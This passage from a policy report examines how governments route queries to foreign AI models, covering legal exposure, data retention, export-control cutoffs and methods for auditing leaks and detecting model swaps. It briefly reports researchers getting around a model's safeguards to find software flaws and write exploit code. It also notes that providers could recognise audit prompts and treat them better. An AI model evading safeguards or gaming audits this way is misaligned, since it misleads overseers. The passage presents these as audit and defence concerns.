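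Fuller logs create another collection of sensitive text that someone could steal. GPT@EC's encryption reduces that danger but also limits who can use the log. Short storage periods reduce it too, but a log kept for a year will be gone if the applicant's appeal reaches a court 14 months after the refusal. The ministry could copy the record of each formal decision into the applicant's file and let the rest of the log expire.

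The available accounts from Britain cover individual departments. Lambert (2025), a data scientist in the Department for Business and Trade, writes about self-hosted models in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence has no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. If a model turned out to have a slant, the ministry would have no central list of the policy papers that model had influenced.

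### Fixed choices and plans for automatic routing

Some governments build applications for a single job so that officials don't have to choose a model. GENAI has offered PLaMo Translate, a translation tool from Preferred Networks, since December 2025. At the end of October 2026, the Digital Agency also launched a prototype that helps officials draft answers to questions from parliament. Those drafts may reveal a policy before a minister announces it.

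This approach would suit the health ministry, which could build one tool for leaflets and another for complaints, each permanently connected to a suitable model. An official using the complaints tool couldn't pick the foreign model by accident, because there would be no menu. She could still paste a complaint into the leaflet tool, so the ministry should put a sensitivity gate on any tool that sends text abroad.

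Agents make fixed choices harder to maintain. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Digital Agency began letting officials build and run their own AI agents on 20 October 2026. The agency published safety standards the same day and plans a personal development environment for around December. With such tools, officials can decide for themselves what an agent reads and which model it uses. A ministry that allows this should set the permitted models centrally, so that an official's agent can't send the staff rota to a model the official couldn't use.

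Two Australian organisations have shown interest in automatic routers. One is Airservices Australia, which runs the country's air traffic control and wants all its staff's AI use to go through a single system. iTnews' *Airservices Australia wants to build an 'AI front door'* describes a system that would send each request to the most suitable model for the task. About 100 people would try it first, followed by more than 3,000. Airservices also wants an unalterable log of every interaction, kept for at least seven years. So far it has only asked companies for information.

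The Department of Finance is looking for a possible replacement for GovAI Chat that could serve about 200,000 people. Gliddon and Pollock report that the requirements include "possible dynamic model switching based on user prompts". The system would have to store and process all data in Australia and pass an assessment for PROTECTED data.

Both plans describe a capability router. The Finance department would largely avoid needing a sensitivity gate by clearing the whole system for the same level of data. A poor choice by the router then wouldn't send a PROTECTED document to a model cleared only for OFFICIAL ones. This is a sound way to make routing safer, but the gate would still have to keep out anything above PROTECTED. Every model would also need approval before officials could use it, which could lengthen the delay in getting new versions. Clearing the whole system for the same level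 wouldn't address value conflicts either.

Under the same idea, the health ministry would route queries automatically among its local models and put a separate gate in front of the foreign one. Mistakes by the capability router would then affect only the quality of an answer.

### When officials go around the system

Rules and routers work only for the queries that officials put through them. *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, warns that restrictive policies drive "significant shadow usage", where staff use tools outside their organisation's control. Airservices gives the spread of "unmanaged point solutions" as a reason for building its single entrance.

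Officials are most tempted to use a private AI account when the permitted tool is worse than the one on their phone. GovAI Chat's first trial excluded the sensitive documents that some officials most need help with. An official with an hour to summarise a long confidential report has a clear reason to use a private account. If they do, the text goes to a foreign company without the government's contract terms, and the government has no record of it.

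The health ministry should include this effect when it compares gates. The stricter gate in the earlier example misses two sensitive queries a day instead of ten, but it also holds back 1,900 harmless ones. Some officials will get tired of the weaker answers and turn to their phones, and then keep using them for sensitive work. If they sent nine sensitive queries a day from their phones, the total leaked would be 11, more than the ten under the original gate, assuming that no officials switched to their phones under that gate.

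This is a reason to improve the permitted tools as well as the gate. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools* page takes this approach, with public tools for low-risk work and secure ones for more sensitive work. For the health ministry, a faster local model for summarising complaints might prevent more leaks than a slightly more accurate detector.

The ministry can count connections from its own network to public chatbots, but it can't see what officials do on their phones. An anonymous survey would help, especially if it asked which tasks officials use public chatbots for and why. If most of them mentioned handling complaints, the ministry would know which local tool to improve first.

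Some officials may also send text to an outside AI model without realising it. The Digital Transformation Agency notes that search engines and office software now include AI features, often without notifying the user. A ministry that blocks chatbot websites therefore also has to check its browser, search engine and word processor settings.

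## Laws, contracts and the loss of access in June 2026

Once a query reaches a foreign company, the company's home government may be able to demand a copy. That government may also be able to stop the company from serving the ministry. A contract can limit what the company keeps, but it can't override the law of the company's home country.

### Who can demand a copy

The main American statute is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. Under this section, companies that provide communication or remote computing services must hand over customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, wherever the data is stored. If an American company keeps the health ministry's queries on its server in the ministry's own capital, an American order can still reach them because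 the company controls them.

Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators need a warrant for the contents of messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. The French senator Richard (2025) explains in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* that a judge must find reasonable grounds to think that the data contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. If American prosecutors suspected that a drug company had bribed officials to win the antiviral contract, they could seek a warrant for the ministry's stored queries about the tender, but they couldn't get one just to find out where the ministry expects cholera.

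American intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers outside the United States. A foreign health official's queries could easily qualify. Congress has struggled to renew Section 702, and in April 2026 it agreed only on an extension to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The ministry's lawyers therefore need to check the current law before each contract. Richard also lists Executive Order 12333, which separately authorises intelligence collection abroad, including in bulk.

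A Chinese host would have similar duties. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, which may work inside and outside the country. India's data protection law also lets the state demand personal data on grounds such as security and public order.

A private lawsuit can change how long a company keeps queries. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats deleted by ordinary users who had no part in the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. The company said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, whose chats it didn't store.

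### What the cloud companies told the French parliament

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data from its servers to foreign authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, answered, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I can't guarantee it"). The Senate's summary of the inquiry, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, treats his answer as evidence that France's dependence on American suppliers is a serious risk.

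Carniaux's answer was about what could happen, and did not say that Microsoft had ever handed over such data. In May 2026, the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She added that its contracts commit it to challenging every demand in court, whether under the CLOUD Act or FISA.

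Amazon's representative similarly said that no request had led AWS, its cloud business, to give the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. When the chairman asked, the representative confirmed that this included secret requests. Google's representative could give only a range of 0 to 500 requests under FISA, because American law forbids the company to say more. He added that the French staff didn't know the exact figure either.

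These denials are good evidence that American authorities don't routinely collect French government files through Microsoft or AWS. They are weaker evidence against secret surveillance, since local managers may not know about it. They also cover only cloud data up to May 2026. The health ministry has to plan years ahead, and a company that has won every challenge so far could still lose a future one.

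### Why a data centre at home doesn't settle the matter

European law partly protects a ministry inside the EU. Under article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has legal force only if it rests on an international agreement. Another EU regulation, from 2023, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data, which would cover the antiviral stock figures. An American company that received a conflicting order would have to break one of the two laws or persuade a court to withdraw the order. The ministry can't know which the company would do.

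ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, doesn't consider encryption enough protection, because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. An ordinary AI service also has to decrypt a query before the model can process it. AWS says its hardware stops its own staff from accessing customers' data. If that also holds for the AI service a ministry uses, an order would be harder to carry out, but the ministry would need to verify the claim.

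France's answer is a security certificate, SecNumCloud, which requires protection from non-European law as well as technical security. Google's representative told the National Assembly that his company can't qualify because it is American. Instead, the French defence company Thales runs a certified cloud, S3NS, on Google's technology, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. Orange and Capgemini have set up a similar company, Bleu, that uses Microsoft's technology.

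The arrangements differ in how well they protect against a demand for data and against a loss of service:

| Arrangement | Could an American company have to hand over queries? | Could the service stop? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's cloud, with a data centre at home | Yes, anything it stores | Yes, at once |
| AWS's separate European cloud | Probably, because Amazon owns it | AWS says it could run even if Europe were cut off |
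| A European company's cloud with American technology | Much less likely, because the European company controls the data | Less suddenly, but the supplier could withdraw its technology |
| An open-weight model on government machines | No, because no outside company receives them | Not by a foreign order, but new versions could stop coming |

The Senate inquiry considered clouds such as Bleu a poor compromise, because France would still depend on technology that an American supplier could withdraw. This objection is fair for a service that must never stop, but if the ministry mainly fears a demand for its files, a European operator solves most of the problem.

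Richard cites a finding by France's national auditors that SecNumCloud services, which offer that protection, cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones. A ministry that spends a million euros a year on uncertified hosting would pay an extra 250,000 to 400,000 euros. If a leak costs 10,000 euros, as in the earlier example, the certificate would have to prevent 25 to 40 leaks a year to pay for itself. Preventing that many is plausible for patient files but not for published leaflets.

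Richard's committee came to a similar conclusion about a bill that would have required this protection for all public data. ANSSI had advised that foreign powers aren't equally interested in everything a public body holds, so the committee limited the requirement to sensitive data. It also exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and delayed the start until 2030.

### What the contracts promise

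AI companies usually promise government customers that they won't store queries after replying, won't train models on them, and will process them in a chosen region. The table shows Anthropic's versions of these promises from *API and data retention*, which covers customers that connect their own software to the company's models.

| Promise | What it covers | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
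| Zero data retention | Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers after replying | Its strongest models by default, some features, content its safety systems flag, and data it must keep by law |
| No training | Anthropic doesn't train models on stored data | The customer can give permission |
| Regional processing | The customer can set where a request is processed | Choosing a region doesn't put the company beyond American law |

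Microsoft makes the regional promise on a larger scale with its EU Data Boundary, which it finished in 2025. The boundary is meant to keep customers' data and its processing within the EU and a few neighbouring countries. This helps with European data protection rules, but it doesn't protect against an order based on who controls the data rather than where it is stored.

A customer with a zero-data-retention contract can easily use features that store data by accident, because Anthropic's software doesn't block them. The batch service, which would suit overnight translation of leaflets, stores jobs for 29 days, and the code execution tool can keep data for up to 30 days. For American health data, Anthropic offers a different arrangement under which its software rejects most requests that use an unapproved feature. The ministry should build a similar block into its own gateway. Otherwise,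 a programmer who switches on code execution for an agent could leave the staff rota on Anthropic's servers for up to a month.

The zero-retention promise also doesn't cover Anthropic's own chat window for office teams. To get zero retention for ordinary questions, the ministry would have to build its own chat window and protect the connection from eavesdroppers. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so a regional health office that opened a new account wouldn't inherit the ministry's terms.

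If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, whatever the contract says about retention. A health ministry is more likely than most customers to trigger a flag with an innocent question, such as how a dangerous virus spreads. The ministry should ask what triggers a flag, who reads the flagged text and whether the company tells the customer.

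### Thirty days of storage for the strongest models

By default, Anthropic stores prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it is investigating misuse or the law requires it to keep them longer. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of these models and their terms, includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026, and their predecessors back to June. The storage rule applies on every platform that offers these models. On Amazon's and Google's AI platforms, the data stays with the cloud provider, which is also an American company.

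The November terms keep thirty-day retention as the default, although some reports give the impression that Anthropic has dropped the rule, as in the CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work, but Anthropic must expressly authorise this and can withdraw it. The option is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic planned to introduce that system in phases from autumn 2026.

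The company has a serious reason for storing queries, arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A hacker might ask for help with an attack in small pieces, none of which would look dangerous alone. But the same method would also reveal a government's secrets, because a month of stored queries is enough to expose a cholera outbreak as well as a hacker.

In the earlier example, the ministry sends 9,130 queries abroad each day. Under the 30-day rule, the provider would hold about 274,000 of them at any time, including about 300 sensitive ones that the gate had missed. An American warrant or a break-in could expose all of them at once. With zero retention, the provider would normally hold almost no past queries, though a new order might still cover future ones.

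The ministry can avoid this by using an older or less capable Claude model, for which eligible customers can still get zero retention. Suppose the older model is right 88% of the time instead of 90%. If a right answer is worth 20 euros and a wrong one costs 20 euros, zero retention costs the ministry an average of 80 cents per query, which is cheap for routine work. For the supply plan, where a mistake costs 2,000 euros, the same two-point difference costs about 40 euros per query. The strongest model is therefore most valuable for work like the supply plan, but it has the worst terms for secrecy.

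It would be better to monitor for misuse without a foreign company storing the text. For GPT@EC, the European Commission replaced its cloud providers' abuse monitoring with its own scanner. CX Today reports that OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to check for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic proposes storage under the customer's control, which is also an improvement, although it would help less if the ministry rented that storage from an American cloud company. In each case, the ministry should find out who can read the text when the monitoring flags it.

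### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to block both models for every foreigner, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It switched both models off for everyone that evening, but its other models stayed available.

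The American directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic shut the models down to comply because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

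Public information about the order's wording comes mainly from Anthropic, which disagreed with the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's account of the wording is the best available, because no competing version has a comparable source.

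The letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order removed a model from hundreds of millions of people because of an ability they could get from other models.

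On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

When the model came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. When the filter blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A ministry that had tested Fable in its first three days would therefore have to test it again and record which model answered each request.

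Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the US government by giving officials early access to powerful new models and notifying them of significant misuse patterns. The published commitments don't mention customers' text, and a pattern of misuse can be described without naming anyone. Still, a foreign ministry whose harmless question about a virus was flagged would want to know whether the notification could identify it, so it should ask for the answer to be written into its contract.

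### What the shutdown means for a ministry

A domestic data centre would have made no difference in June, because the order depended on who was using the model. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, but a foreign ministry would still have lost access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If such checks become normal, the next order could apply only to foreign users, and American customers would have less reason to press for its removal.

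Buying from a second American company gives only partial protection. According to DW, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so an order could affect several American companies at once. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent legal process, so another order is possible even if everyone regards the June one as a mistake.

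The cost of an interruption depends mostly on the fallback. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5.2% of a year. If such a cutoff happened once a year and each query left unanswered cost the ministry 500 euros, as in the earlier example, the average cost would be 26 euros per query, far more than the 6 euros that the foreign model's better answers are worth. But if the local model takes over and is right 75% of the time instead of 90%, the ministry loses only those 6 euros per query on the affected days, for an average cost of about 31 cents per query.

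Most real customers had an even easier fallback in June, because Anthropic's other models kept working. Fable had also been out for only three days, so few offices can have reorganised their work around it. The case is good evidence that a government can cut off a model within hours, but weak evidence of how much a cutoff would harm a ministry that had used a model for two years, and whose staff may have forgotten how to draw up a supply plan without it.

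The ministry can run a drill to test whether the local server can handle the extra work and whether officials use their phones instead. It would switch off the foreign model for an hour without warning. On a normal day, that would affect about 1,140 queries and cost about 6,800 euros in worse answers.

### Chips and weights also come from abroad

A local model protects the ministry from a sudden cutoff, but the ministry still needs foreign chips to run it and, in most cases, foreign weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule change on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The US government cited the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The rule exempts sales to qualifying buyers with headquarters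 in the United States, as long as the exporter reports them.

American licensing rules for chips could push a government towards the foreign model. A supplier needs an American licence to sell advanced chips to a ministry in Malaysia for its own server room, but an American cloud company may not need one to install the same chips in a data centre nearby. The ministry can keep running the chips it already has, and a small translation model may not need the most advanced ones. But if the ministry needs more computing power at short notice, such as during an epidemic, the licence requirement could delay it.

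The rule also restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A data centre that already does so must get a licence within 90 days to continue. A ministry that uses a Chinese company's model from a data centre in Southeast Asia should therefore check whether the service depends on such a licence.

At the same time, the US government formally removed a January 2025 export category for AI model weights. It had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the regulation that created the category. The removal makes ordinary trade in weights simpler, but it doesn't protect customers from a special order such as the Fable directive, which came more than a year after the May 2025 announcement.

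China may also restrict supply. In October 2026 it drafted restrictions on exporting frontier model weights. Copies a government has already downloaded would keep working, but a ministry that got no new weights for two years would fall roughly two years further behind unless its own engineers could improve the old model.

The draft may change before it takes effect, and American and European companies also publish weights. A sensible ministry would still store a complete copy of each model it relies on, including the licence and the software needed to run it. It would also test a model from a second country, so that if its complaint summaries run on a Chinese model, for example, a Swiss or American one is ready to replace it.

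### National models or managed dependence

Some governments respond to these risks by training a national model. Others accept depending on foreign suppliers, but limit what they send abroad and keep a replacement ready. The loss of access in June 2026 strengthened the case for national models, because it showed that even customers in allied countries can be cut off overnight. A national model is also the only one whose training a government can fully control.

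Cost is the main argument against building a national frontier model. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a single large training run could cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. In the example, the foreign model's better answers are worth at most 6 euros per query, or about 14 million euros over a year of 250 working days. Even if a national model gave the ministry all of that benefit, about 70 ministries of the same size would have to use it to recover a billion euros in a year. The model would probably be out of date by the end of that year.

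A national model has benefits that this calculation leaves out, such as trained engineers and a stronger position in negotiations. It also doesn't need to be the best in the world, as Ticino's use of Apertus for confidential translation shows. South Korea's five entries in Stanford HAI's count of notable models suggest that a medium-sized country can build respectable models if it has strong companies of its own, which most governments don't have.

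Scale, which sells to governments, objects to home-built models and strict purchasing rules, but its objections are stronger against training a model from scratch than against running one locally. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate puts the cost of running open-weight models for all of a government's ministries at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and doing so would keep the government safe from an order like the one in June. For most countries this is better value than a national frontier model. If open-weight models handle a country's language badly, its government has good reason to train one of them further on its own texts.

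Strict rules can also harm the domestic industry they are meant to help. According to Richard, France's competition authority has warned that a general requirement for highly secure hosting could shut out young European companies, because they can't afford the investment needed for certification.

One weakness of managed dependence is that governments tend to postpone managing it. In 2019 France chose Microsoft to host its national platform for health research data, in an arrangement that was supposed to last two years. According to the Senate inquiry, a French host appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Six years later the data was still with Microsoft, because the government had never carried out its plan to move it. The inquiry concluded that moving the data would now cost far more than choosing a protected host at the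 start would have.

A purchasing rule can make that kind of delay harder. Japan's DS-920, the Digital Agency's guideline on buying and using generative AI, covers overseas servers and replaceable models. The health ministry could turn both into contract terms. For servers, the supplier would have to name every country where it processes or stores queries, including logs and backups, and every company that can read them. It would also have to report any change before making it.

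To make its AI model replaceable, the ministry would keep its instructions, test questions and records in a form that works with other suppliers, and run the same tests on a replacement before signing. If the replacement translates leaflets equally well but produces a worse supply plan, the ministry would know to practise supply planning by hand. The contract should let the ministry leave without a penalty if a foreign government restricts the service or the provider lengthens its storage period.

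## How to audit the routing for leaks and changed answers

The ministry's rules set out what may go abroad, and its contracts set out what a provider may keep. Auditors have to find out what really went abroad, and whether the answers that came back changed the ministry's work. They can go about it in this order:

1. List every path by which text can reach a foreign model.
2. Compare the network's records with the routing records, to find queries that nobody logged.
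3. Read a sample of the queries that went abroad.
4. Plant fake sensitive queries and see where the router sends them.
5. Make the local model fail, and plant more.
6. Repeat all this after each change of model, rule or software.

Someone outside the team that runs the router should audit it, because a team tends to test for the failures it has already thought of.

### Finding the paths that nobody logged

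Most text sent to a foreign model will pass through the ministry's gateway, but some may bypass it. A router may send queries to OpenAI just to turn them into embeddings, or a word processor may include an AI feature that the ministry didn't request. Auditors can find most of these paths by collecting every access key, every invoice from an AI or cloud company, and every program setting that contains an outside address.

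Auditors can compare the totals in the routing record with those in the provider's usage report. If the record lists 9,130 foreign requests for one day and the report lists 9,190, the other 60 may be retries that the gateway didn't log or requests from a programmer's script with its own key. Auditors should compare request counts or token totals instead of connections, since one encrypted connection can carry many requests. The comparison still misses requests from officials' phones and requests to any service whose address nobody recognised.

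Better logging can't replace this step. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that exposes tampering with the events it records, but it expressly excludes completeness from the log's goals, so events that bypass the log go undetected. The ministry can make such bypasses rarer by giving access keys only to the gateway and having the firewall block every other route to an AI company.

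### How many queries to read

In the running example, 10 of the 9,130 queries that go abroad each day are sensitive. If auditors pick 1,000 of the 9,130 at random, each leak has an 11% chance of being picked. The chance of finding none is therefore about 0.89 to the power of ten, or 31%, and auditors who find none might wrongly report that the gate works.

More generally, if a share *r* of the queries are leaks, the chance that *n* random queries contain none is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is 3, so after *n* clean queries the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. A thousand clean queries only show that the rate is below 0.3%, or 27 leaks a day. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean queries. At a minute each, one person would need 500 hours to read them, or about three months of work.

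Reviewers also miss some leaks. If they catch only 80%, the audit needs 37,500 clean queries for the same result. The auditors can measure the catch rate by secretly mixing 50 known sensitive queries into the sample. If the reviewers flag 40, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66%, which would require a sample of about 45,000.

A leak or two in the sample doesn't make the goal impossible, but it raises the price:

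| Leaks found in the sample | 95% upper limit on the rate | Queries needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

(These limits hold only if the auditors fix the sample size in advance. If they keep reading until the numbers look good, the true rate may be higher than the limit suggests.)

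The ministry's own break-even limit was looser, at 0.03%, and showing that a gate meets it takes 10,000 sampled queries with no leaks. A gate just inside the limit would rarely pass this test, so random sampling is a poor way to confirm that a gate is acceptable, though it exposes a bad one fairly quickly. The stricter gate, for example, leaks two of the 7,602 queries it lets through, or 0.026%, so a sample of 10,000 such queries would contain 2.6 leaks on average and would contain none only 7% of the time.

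The auditors should spread the sample over several weeks. This gives a fair estimate of the leak rate for those weeks even if the leaks came in bursts, though it can't predict how an outbreak would change the rate. They should also read some of the 870 queries a day that the gate doesn't send to the foreign model. Reading 200 of these would show what share were harmless, to within about seven percentage points.

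### Reading the riskiest queries first

Auditors find more leaks if they focus on queries with warning signs, such as a long attachment or an author who handles patient files. Suppose 500 of the day's 9,130 foreign-bound queries have a warning sign, and these contain eight of the ten leaks. The auditors read all 500, plus 500 chosen at random from the rest. If they recognize every leak they read, they find about eight, compared with about one in a random sample of 1,000 from all the foreign-bound queries.

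To estimate the day's total, the auditors have to weight each leak they find. A leak from the first group counts once, and one from the second counts about 17 times because they read only one in 17 of those queries. About one audit in nine would find a leak in the second group and estimate a total of 25 or more, while the others would find none there and estimate eight. The average over many audits is right, but a single day's estimate is unreliable.

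Dropping the second group would be a mistake. If auditors check 500 of its queries and find no leaks, the group could still contain up to 52 leaks a day. After 20 days and 10,000 queries without a leak, that limit falls to 2.6 a day. Auditors should also be careful about using the gate's risk scores as the warning sign. The gate has already passed all these queries, so the leaks it is worst at detecting may have the lowest scores.

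### Planting test queries

Planted test queries reveal leaks much faster than random sampling, because the auditors already know they are all sensitive. If a gate misses 2% of sensitive queries, 150 planted ones have a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss. Random sampling would need about 2,700 queries for the same chance, even with perfect reviewers.

Each planted query should contain an invented detail that appears nowhere else, such as a patient number or clinic name. The auditors can then search the gateway's outgoing traffic for that detail before the traffic is encrypted. They should plant queries through ordinary officials' accounts and along every path on the list, including in a file that an agent will open halfway through a task. The queries should cover every language the staff use, and some should disguise an identifier, for instance by spelling out a number in words.

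The fake queries used in an audit must look real. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially built test prompts and treat them better than normal traffic. A contractor that runs the ministry's router would have the same opportunity and a similar motive.

An unpublished policy is harder to fake safely than a patient's record. If the auditors invent a plan to move a clinic and it is too believable, a leak could start a rumour about a real place, or an official might act on it. A fair compromise is to invent a clinic in a real district and keep a sealed list of every fake. Even then, a good result covers only the kinds of secret the auditors thought to test.

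### Breaking the local model on purpose

The auditors next plant queries while part of the system is failing. They should stop the local model, slow it down until requests time out, fill its queue, and make it refuse a task. They should also switch off the gate's detector. If the detector doesn't reply, the router has to treat the query as sensitive, because treating a missing reply as "nothing found" would send every query abroad.

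A dozen planted queries are enough for each of these tests, because a wrong fallback setting usually affects every query and so shows up on the first one.

Unannounced changes are the hardest to respond to. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Each check requests a single token and records the probability the model assigned to it. The paper reports 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Monitoring an endpoint this way costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

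Only some providers reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. It uses prompts for which a model is about equally likely to choose either of two words, so even a small change to the model can alter its answer. At that price, the ministry could check its foreign models every day and repeat the audit whenever the test detects a change. The test doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

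### Comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them

Auditors can run queries that have already gone abroad through the local model and compare the answers without revealing anything new to anyone. Sending sensitive queries to the foreign model would expose them, so auditors need invented cases for complaints and benefit claims.

Reviewers read the two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The auditors first remove giveaways, such as a model's name or its usual style of heading, and afterwards ask the reviewers to guess which model wrote each one. If much more than half the guesses are right, the blinding failed.

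The reviewers will find many differences, most of them unrelated to values. Suppose an official asks which of two vaccines to buy, one Chinese and one American, and attaches the trial results. The auditors make four versions of the request by swapping the country names and the order of the vaccines, then run each version several times.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The recommendation follows the country's name, in either order | A value conflict |
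| The model recommends whichever vaccine comes first | A flaw in how it handles lists |
| The model misreads the trial results in every version | A lack of skill |
| Identical requests get different recommendations | Random variation |

A country's name can also be relevant to the answer. If one of the countries has recently blocked vaccine exports, an answer that favors the other may be justified. Before calling the pattern a bias, the auditors should ask the officials whether the name ought to matter.

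They also need enough cases. Suppose they swap the names in 200 such tasks. In 170, the recommended country switches with the names, and in the other 30 the model picks the same country both times, choosing the American vaccine in 24 tasks and the Chinese one in six. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in only about one in 700 audits. Small tests are much less convincing. If the local model mentions a surgeon's mistake in nine of ten summaries and the foreign one in four of ten, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

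In some pairs, both answers will be accurate and differ only in emphasis. No answer key can settle those, so several reviewers with different political views should read them. If two reviewers disagree about a pair as often as the models do, the audit's results reflect differences between the reviewers rather than between the models.

### Testing whether the provider swapped the model

All these results apply only to the model the auditors tested. A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, and a single answer won't reveal the switch. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a study that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama because their answers differed statistically from those of the advertised model. This doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers also add their own hidden instructions, which the paper shows can cause a text-based test to flag them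 wrongly. *AgentProv*'s own test is based on which tools an agent chooses, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, handles honest differences another way. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses a copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each reply is. An honest provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the software adjusts for that shift. It then counts the replies that still look odd and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

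This requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on the closed models that the ministry most wants to check. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test called IRIS that doesn't need the weights. IRIS asks the model for random numbers, which models are bad at producing, and each model is biased in its own way. The test then compares the replies with those from an endpoint that the auditor trusts.

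A third approach needs the provider's help. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sends queries that look like any other user's, then requires the provider to prove cryptographically how it computed some of the answers.

| Test | Accuracy | Cost | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | With 200 requests, caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. False alarms reached 6.9% at worst | Under 16 cents, plus two to eight minutes on an AI chip | Swaps in closed models, and some between near relatives. In one set-up it caught none |
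| IRIS | With 80 requests, caught a 30% swap 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms | 80 short requests, plus the reference samples | Swaps between close relatives, and changes to the trusted endpoint itself |
| *IMMACULATE* | About 3,000 audited queries give a 95% chance of catching a 10% swap, if only 1% of the swapped answers give themselves away | About 1% of the provider's capacity | Rare changes aimed at particular customers |

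The trusted endpoint for a closed model normally belongs to the company that made it. The ministry can therefore use IRIS to catch a reseller who swaps Claude for a cheaper model, but IRIS gives it no independent standard for checking Anthropic.

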